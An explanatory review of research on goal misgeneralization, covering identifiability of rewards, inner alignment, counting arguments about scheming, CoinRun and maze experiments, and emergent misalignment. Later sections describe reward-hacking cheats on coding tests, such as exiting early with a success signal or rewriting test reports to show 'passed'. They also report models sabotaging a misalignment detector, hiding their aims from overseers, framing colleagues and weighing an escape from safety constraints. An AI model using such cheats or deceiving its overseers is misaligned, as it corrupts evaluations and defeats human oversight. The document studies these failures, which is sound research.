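Success on ten tasks where the proxy fails half the time multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 1,024. If the proxy fails only 1% of the time, the same change takes about 690 tasks. Success in mazes where the doors are red doesn't change the odds at all, however many mazes there are. Changing the size of the mazes or the colour of the walls makes the tasks look more diverse, but doesn't help distinguish a system that seeks doors from one that seeks red things.

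Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a well-chosen variety of environments helps an observer work out an agent's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. Their simulated agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, of which one was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. An observer tried to recover these values by watching the agent in mazes made by adding walls to the grid.

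With one maze, every combination of maze and method that Amin and Singh tried left an error of more than 5 on at least one square. With 25 random mazes, the largest error fell to about 0.97. When a program chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining possibilities as it could, the largest error reached that level after 16 mazes and fell to 0.27 after 25. Random mazes seemed to have stopped helping by the 25th, probably because new ones added little information.

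Ngo and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many of the accidental links between rewards and other features, but perhaps not all. Many real tasks require resources, so a system could learn to pursue resources for their own sake even if its training tasks were very diverse. Some unintended goals, such as getting reward, also lead to success on every rewarded task by definition.

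### How many goals fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an agent's behaviour in one known environment, assuming that the agent acts optimally. In Amin and Singh's notation, a reward R fits the observed policy π if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

- R lists the reward for each state the agent can be in.
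- P_π gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and P_a gives them for an agent that takes action a.
- I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to states of higher value.

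Many rewards satisfy this. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every behaviour then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell therefore suggested rules for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. These rules reflect the researcher's preferences, and nothing in the behaviour confirms them. When Amin and Singh made the penalty too strong in their mazes, the method inferred a reward of zero everywhere.

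Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes what an agent does. The second is that a particular environment may not separate two different rewards, which new environments can resolve. An observer who can rebuild the environment at will can use a simple procedure to recover any reward that isn't constant, up to those harmless changes. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, then adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about twenty environments are enough, since each one can test many states at once.

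This gives some support to inferring a goal from success, but only if the agent acts optimally in every environment, its reward stays the same, and the observer sees what it would do in every state. Developers of language models can't meet any of these conditions exactly.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains ambiguous about a reward even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is often harmless if the environment stays the same, because a reward inferred from optimal behaviour leads to the same optimal behaviour. It can matter when actions have different consequences in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. An agent that values both at 1 and an agent that values A at 10 and B at −8 will treat the action identically, because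 its average value is 1 for both. If the action leads to B 90% of the time after deployment, its average value is still 1 for the first agent but −6.2 for the second.

The paper proves more generally that, for many kinds of data, including optimal behaviour, a reward that fits perfectly in training can assign any average value to actions whose consequences have changed. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. It shows that behaviour in one environment can't guarantee anything about behaviour in another, but not that a trained network is likely to have a reward that fits in training and gives the wrong values elsewhere.

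### Agents that make mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. The agent's behaviour then has two hidden causes, a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. Any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, a chess player who keeps winning may be a good player who wants to win, or may want to lose but be bad at choosing losing moves. The paper is about learning what people want, but the same problem arises for any agent whose competence is unknown.

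The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
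- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that contains any correct explanation of the behaviour can compute the behaviour from it and then construct each of these explanations in a few extra lines, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest correct explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra lines, so the explanation that the chess player wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to win.

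The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, reasoning from how intricate human biases are. They conclude that people who judge each other's aims must share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

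Observing the agent in more environments can't resolve this ambiguity, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment. The ambiguity is less worrying for a developer who only wants to predict the system's behaviour, but it matters if the system later becomes more competent while its goal stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it removes. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

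### Inner and outer alignment

The robot's designers may have rewarded it correctly every time. Hubinger and colleagues separate this kind of failure from a bad reward by distinguishing the objective that training uses to select a system from the objective the system uses to select its actions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the network has a *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the *base objective*, here the reward. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective matches the intended goal, and *inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. Premise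 1 asserts outer alignment on the training tasks, and premise 3 adds inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and argmax means the choice that makes the quantity after it largest. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects that score only through the policy it produces. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons behave identically. A careful observer would see from the delay before each reward that the light is what earns it, but selection by behaviour alone can still produce either agent.

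The scheme applies only to networks that search for actions in this way, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise general test for identifying them. A network that instead follows many habits could also do the wrong thing in new situations, even though it has no objective that could be misaligned.

### Counting the possible goals

If the training tasks don't separate the candidate goals, something else must determine which one the system learns. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most systems that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because there are many ways to match the base objective in training and only one of them matches it everywhere.

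Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about *schemers*, systems that do well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to score well for now. Under Bayes' rule, success in training is especially weak evidence against scheming, because a sufficiently capable schemer would succeed on every task where it expected its behaviour to affect training, however varied the tasks were.

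Belrose and Pope reply that such counting would also wrongly imply that a trained network should almost never be able to add. For the addition problem, the number of functions that agree with all 992 training examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly every other sum wrong. Training usually avoids such functions even though networks can represent them. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks had weights close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

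Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle about a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. Similarly, a count of possible goals depends on how one divides them up.

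In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others answered that one should count programs or settings of a network's weights instead of functions. A simple rule leaves more of the program free to vary, so more programs implement it. Suppose a program has 40 bits and the intended goal takes up 20 of them. The other 20 can be anything, which gives about a million versions. A rival goal that takes up 30 bits has only 1,024 versions, but a thousand such rivals together also have about a million. If the thousand rivals take up only 20 bits each, their versions outnumber those of the intended goal by a thousand to one. This way of counting explains why networks learn to add, but unintended goals could still dominate. Whether they do depends on how complex each goal is for a network, which nobody has measured. Belrose doubts that networks' tendency to learn simple functions has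 anything to do with program length.

The addition example refutes the plain count, but it doesn't justify inferring the goal from success. It shows that networks tend to learn rules that extend to new cases. Heading for doors and heading for red things both extend to new cases, so evidence that a network generalises can't show which of the two it has learned.

Belrose and Pope object more radically that goals aren't definite things inside a system that training has to get right. They compare the worry to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In their view, the frog has no precise inner goal, and natural selection only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. Belrose has since added that they didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.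 The objection does remove some empty questions, but it leaves the practical question of whether the frog would snap at black pellets, which its success with flies doesn't answer.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train systems. It suggests that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution routinely produces legs. A critic in the comments replied that nearly every reasonable way of describing the possible goals leaves very little room for friendly ones, unless one builds the friendliness in. That may be true of a network with random weights. But a language model starts from text full of people being helpful and honest, and also of people who only seem to be, so a developer can learn little about it from a count over random networks.

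### What networks find easy to learn

Some goals may also be easier for a network to learn than others, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that the easy ones will often be proxies. There are so many unintended goals that a few are probably simpler than the intended one. A proxy can also save computation. For example, a robot that directly values a clean floor doesn't have to work out each time why clean floors matter to its owner. Since training improves a network in small steps, a system might also become good at pursuing proxies before it has the understanding that the intended goal requires.

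A bias towards simplicity can also lead a system to learn the goal its developer intended. Ngo and colleagues point out that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", which would explain InstructGPT's success in French. In the maze, redness is probably easier to detect than being a door, so the same bias could produce a proxy instead of the intended goal.

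Belrose and Pope find appeals to simplicity too vague to support predictions. If "simple" just means "likely to be learned", the argument is circular, and if it means something else, someone has to show that networks tend to learn what is simple in that sense. They also argue that scheming conflicts with what researchers know about networks, which tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that nobody is watching. This may make schemers less likely, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary proxy goal, which requires no such change.

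Experience suggests that an AI system can often learn the intended goal easily once a few training tasks favour it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to correct this.

### The analogy with evolution

Evolution is the best-known example of success without the corresponding goal. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Humans have been very good at this, but few of them care about spreading their genes. They care about food, friends, sex and avoiding pain, which were correlated with reproduction in their ancestors' environment. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution produced these proxies because they are easier to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its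 toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

They present this as an illustration and a proof that such a mismatch can occur, and don't expect the analogy to hold up under scrutiny. One difference is that early humans had no way of knowing that genes existed, so evolution would have had to build the whole concept into the brain. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from AI systems, so it may represent the intended goal much more easily. Developers can also inspect a system, change its tasks and train it again. Belrose expects this greater control to make AI systems much better aligned than humans are.

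Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy to argue that AI systems trained by current methods would have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is an extended metaphor, not a theory that data could refute. The analogy is indeed weak as a forecast, because it is a single case with a different kind of learner, but one case is enough for a counterexample to premise 3. An observer who watched our ancestors raise children for ten thousand generations could have concluded that they wanted to spread their genes. When contraception later let people have sex without having children, a great many chose to do so.

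## When does a successful agent turn out to pursue something else?

Researchers can train an agent with a correct reward, then change its surroundings so that the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that played simple video games. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

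### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, and it learned to get there reliably. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

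An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent in the same way, and the agent reached the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves reached it in 55.5%, and the agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also repeated the experiment, and its agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

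Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in even 2% of training levels, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents on wider and wider ranges of coin positions, and found that an agent trained with the coin at random places in only the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. This helped, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

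In another version, the agent got a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This is close to Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical maze with red doors. Choosing the gem is an error only if the developer cared about the shape, and nothing in training could have shown that. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will pick up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

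The third game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. At test time the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

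### Lost ability and misdirected ability

A system can fail in a new situation because its abilities don't carry over, or because it competently does something else. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* only for the second case, where the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour in the new situation fits some other goal. They count a system as able to do a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well. Their definition also assumes that the feedback in training was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking.

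Their main example shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner program that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

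When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost some of its ability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. But in training the partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to use that information to decide whether to follow.

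Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that another team had built to learn from demonstrations. This makes it better evidence than CoinRun that the problem arises in practice, because the CoinRun researchers arranged the coincidence themselves.

A system's own success can also put it in a new situation. In another of their experiments, an agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, cutting faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. In runs where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

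### How much variety is enough

More varied training is the obvious remedy. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Picking up a shield let an agent destroy a monster but earned no reward. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always faced monsters, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

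Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training levels vary too little to correct an agent that pursues a proxy goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the proxy loses reward only on a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then falls at most α short of the best possible average. If training stops within ε of that average, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting agent may still pursue the proxy. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average, and training may never correct this.

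The theorem shows only that this can happen, so the researchers tested whether it does in mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained on random levels went for the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels put the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys-and-chests game, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every environment.

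Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average score on any other mix of the same levels.

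In practice, the method has to estimate regret and find the rare levels that separate the two goals. When 1% of levels separated cheese from corner, every version produced mice that went for the cheese. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. One version that estimated these scores did worse than training on random levels in the keys-and-chests game. If no training level separates the goals, the method has none to select unless it can create one by editing other levels.

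The order of training matters too. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. An agent can therefore succeed at a new goal while keeping an old one. But nothing in the second stage discouraged the old preference, so this doesn't show that corrective tasks would fail.

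### Candidate rewards and advice from a language model

A developer who doesn't know which features are ambiguous could use a program to look for them. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, which received images from 50 new CoinRun levels but no rewards from them. It produced two candidate rewards that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. They trained one agent on the average of the two, and another on the right one, which a person picked after looking at an image typical of each.

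| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The person's choice gave only one bit of information, but it distinguished the two goals, which scores from the original levels could not do, however many were collected. The improvement is real but incomplete, and it comes from one game with only two candidates, one of which was right. There is also no score for an agent trained from the start with moved coins, so it is hard to say how much of the problem remained.

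Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4, to help train the mouse in the cheese maze. They paused training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 samples of the mouse's behaviour. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its choices. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes, with this reward model as the grader.

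The experiment tested ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in training, and GPT-4's feedback improved performance on the test mazes for seven of them. The feedback made no difference when the cheese was always in the same corner square, because every attempt that reached the corner also reached the cheese. GPT-4 judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A grader can therefore help an agent with a task that the grader can't do. However, this grader had been told that the goal was the cheese, and the agent still needed training mazes in which knowing this changed the score.

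### Accidental patterns in language models

Language models learn from much more varied data than a mouse in a maze, but their data also contains coincidences. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the closest counterpart to CoinRun, a model rewarded for correct answers to multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, yet the model learned to choose by position, and its choices no longer matched its written reasoning.

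Shah and colleagues' language-model examples are less clear. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" This involved only examples in the prompt, with no training by reward. They also suggested that InstructGPT explained how to steal from a grocery store because its training had mostly rewarded informative answers to harmless questions. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may also have rewarded harmful answers, in which case the reward was at fault.

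The broadest evidence comes from Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk can also contain patterns that nobody intended, such as a style of question that appears mostly in requests for code. Murray and colleagues traced several such patterns in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data:

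- About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.
- The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one set of programming exercises. Asked a question in formal language, the model sometimes wrote code that nobody wanted.
- One set of mathematics problems paired formula markup with a Python algebra module that the model can't run. Adding the markup to other problems made the model use the module 50% more often. It invented the module's output and got more answers wrong.

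To test whether the examples caused the first pattern, the researchers trained more models on altered data. Removing the rejections, or adding true claims with correct answers, made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. As in CoinRun, the fix was to include cases where the intended rule and the accidental one gave different results, which was easy once someone knew what to look for.

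These patterns came from training on example answers, so they show how models generalise from correct data but not what reward adds. Later training by reward didn't reliably remove them. In Tülu 3 it strengthened some and weakened others, and the use of the algebra module persisted even after training that rewarded correct mathematical answers.

Larger models have the problem too. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same example answers, and the patterns that Murray and colleagues measured appeared in all three, most consistently in the smallest. The researchers also used an automated search to find failures in commercial models from late 2025. The search produced 75 prompts for each model. GPT-5.1 wrongly refused all of its prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused 1%. In a separate search, Opus 4.5 wrote unnecessary code in response to 32%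 of the prompts. These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use or whether newer models are better overall. But the failures weren't flukes, since rewording the prompts reduced them only slightly.

More variety has inconsistent effects. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on data in which an accidental pattern was rare or common. The models often, but not always, did worse when the pattern was common, and no method was best throughout. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined models that had learned from documents about a written charter for their behaviour. The models generalised inconsistently to clauses that later training had left out. The documents helped less when researchers replaced demonstrations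 of those clauses with descriptions of models that followed them. This is a problem for developers who hope to teach principles for situations they can't demonstrate.

### Goals and habits

An agent that runs right out of habit can count as pursuing the wrong goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some other task well. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal or want anything. The distinction between a habit and a goal still matters for prediction, because a system that steers towards an outcome will look for another route when something blocks the usual one, while a system acting from habit will just fail.

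In one test, Langosco and colleagues changed CoinRun so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of a level. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases where it got that far, it kept going right. The network that PPO trains to predict reward, however, predicted the most reward just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the two parts of the system had learned different proxies. The evidence supports saying that the part that chose the moves "moves right while avoiding obstacles", but not much more.

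The maze results are harder to explain as habit. The walls differ from maze to maze, and a mouse often has to move away from the corner to reach it, so always moving in the same direction wouldn't work. The agent that followed its partner also had to adjust to a route it couldn't know in advance.

One can make the comparison formal by asking whether a goal or a rule explains the behaviour better. For an observed path τ, and with even odds beforehand,

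P(goal-directed | τ) = p_goal(τ) / (p_goal(τ) + p_rule(τ)).

Here p_goal is the probability of the path for an agent that heads for a destination with occasional mistakes, averaged over many possible destinations. p_rule is the probability of the path for an agent that follows a fixed rule, choosing each move from what is directly ahead, averaged over many such rules. Langosco and colleagues tested this method on scripted paths in a simple grid. It gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong square a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave 7% to one that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. These results are sensible, but the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the result depends on which goals and rules one includes.

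Choices between unfamiliar options provide another kind of evidence. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and gave each object a single score for how strongly it attracted a given agent. In 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Unrelated reflexes would be unlikely to produce such a consistent ranking, and no reward in training had required one. But the ranking could still come from a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours, without planning.

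Many of the language-model failures look more like habits than goals. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes denies that correct sums are correct. It answered no every time Murray and colleagues asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A model trying to contradict the user would have answered no to both questions.

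## How far does what is rewarded on one task spread to others?

A language model uses the same weights for every text, so training on one task can change its answers to unrelated requests. The accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues traced mostly had small effects, but other experiments have produced much broader changes, some harmful and some beneficial.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained language models on examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Some answers claimed that humans should be enslaved, and others praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Broad bad behaviour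 that follows training on a narrow bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

Two control datasets help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security lesson. Models trained on either dataset showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. So the insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the user had not asked for it, which fits the view that training makes a model play the sort of character who would give the answers it learns from.

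Lost ability is another possible cause, since a damaged model might answer many kinds of questions badly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared models trained with the same settings and random seed, so that only the example answers differed. The larger shifts in behaviour depended on the content of those answers, and lost ability alone could not explain them. The spread is also uneven. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a model's misbehaviour in a new situation depends strongly on how similar its internal activity is to that on the training examples.

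These models learned by imitation. Training by reward can reinforce bad behaviour only if the model produces it and scores well for it, as when it cheats on a coding test and passes.

### Cheating on real coding tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes three of these cheats. The first ends the program with a success signal before any test runs. The second returns an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. The third changes the testing software's report so that every result reads "passed".

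In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats. In the other, the model learned about them through *synthetic document finetuning*, which instils a belief by training a model on invented documents written as if the belief were true. The documents in this experiment looked like news articles, research papers and blog posts.

As the model learned to cheat pervasively, its behaviour also changed elsewhere. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists changes that included pretending to be aligned, disrupting monitors, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately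 that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then wrote a harmless answer about wanting to help people, although no one had trained or instructed it to deceive.

Another test shows why actions alone can be misleading. The model was working as a customer service agent when it received a hidden offer from hackers to free it from its safety constraints if it installed a back door for them. It declined, but in its reasoning it had weighed the chance to escape those constraints against the risk of getting caught, and decided that the risk was too high.

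### Good behaviour in conversation only

Dubiński and colleagues report that standard safety training reduced these models' misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that as much as 70% of that misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where a model uses tools to do a job.

The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so a model could earn full reward by behaving better only in conversation, as the mouse did by heading for the corner while the cheese stayed there. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training examples shift a model's general tendencies and also teach it tendencies tied to particular contexts. On their account, training on good conversations can undo the general shift but leave in place the bad tendencies tied to programming tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that more varied safety training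 did work in the Anthropic experiment, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

### Mixed results with other models

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's training tasks or Claude's weights, so in March 2026 Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. In their first version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most of the settings tried. The second version used about 70,000 invented documents and gave no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in that version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

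Cheating spread to other bad behaviour much less consistently. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in the four Olmo runs that used documents:

| Run | Open questions from Betley and colleagues | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| 7 billion weights, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
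| 32 billion weights, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 32 billion weights, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager breaks a rule, and it can fabricate the violation. Most of the overall score comes from this one test, where the rate was an alarming 65%. The smaller Olmo model also drifted towards misalignment when it had the same training with the cheats disabled, so cheating doesn't explain all of the drift. The larger model was more misaligned with the cheats enabled than with them disabled, and the difference was statistically significant.

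The results may differ from Anthropic's partly because of the grading. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge because the original judges sometimes counted garbled or confused answers from small models as misaligned. They also suggest that open models may associate cheating with bad character less strongly than Claude does, or may have memorised the three cheats.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Their 103 programming problems had incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed and the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

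The strongest contrary result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov (June 2026). They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide variety of flawed coding tasks without telling the models about the flaws. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it found that it could replace a basic system program with one that always reports success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks. In one, where the models had to speed up a calculation, they did the long parts before the timer started. Yet on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, misalignment stayed near zero, apart from occasional failures that Kimi had also shown before training.

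Both models can develop emergent misalignment, since they did so when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples. They suspect that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait with malicious associations. Such documents can't be essential, because Jose and Stastny saw the spread with only hints in the prompt. But a model that has read about a cheat, whether in documents or in a prompt, may interpret its own cheating differently from one that finds the cheat by itself. This remains a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks, models and training methods.

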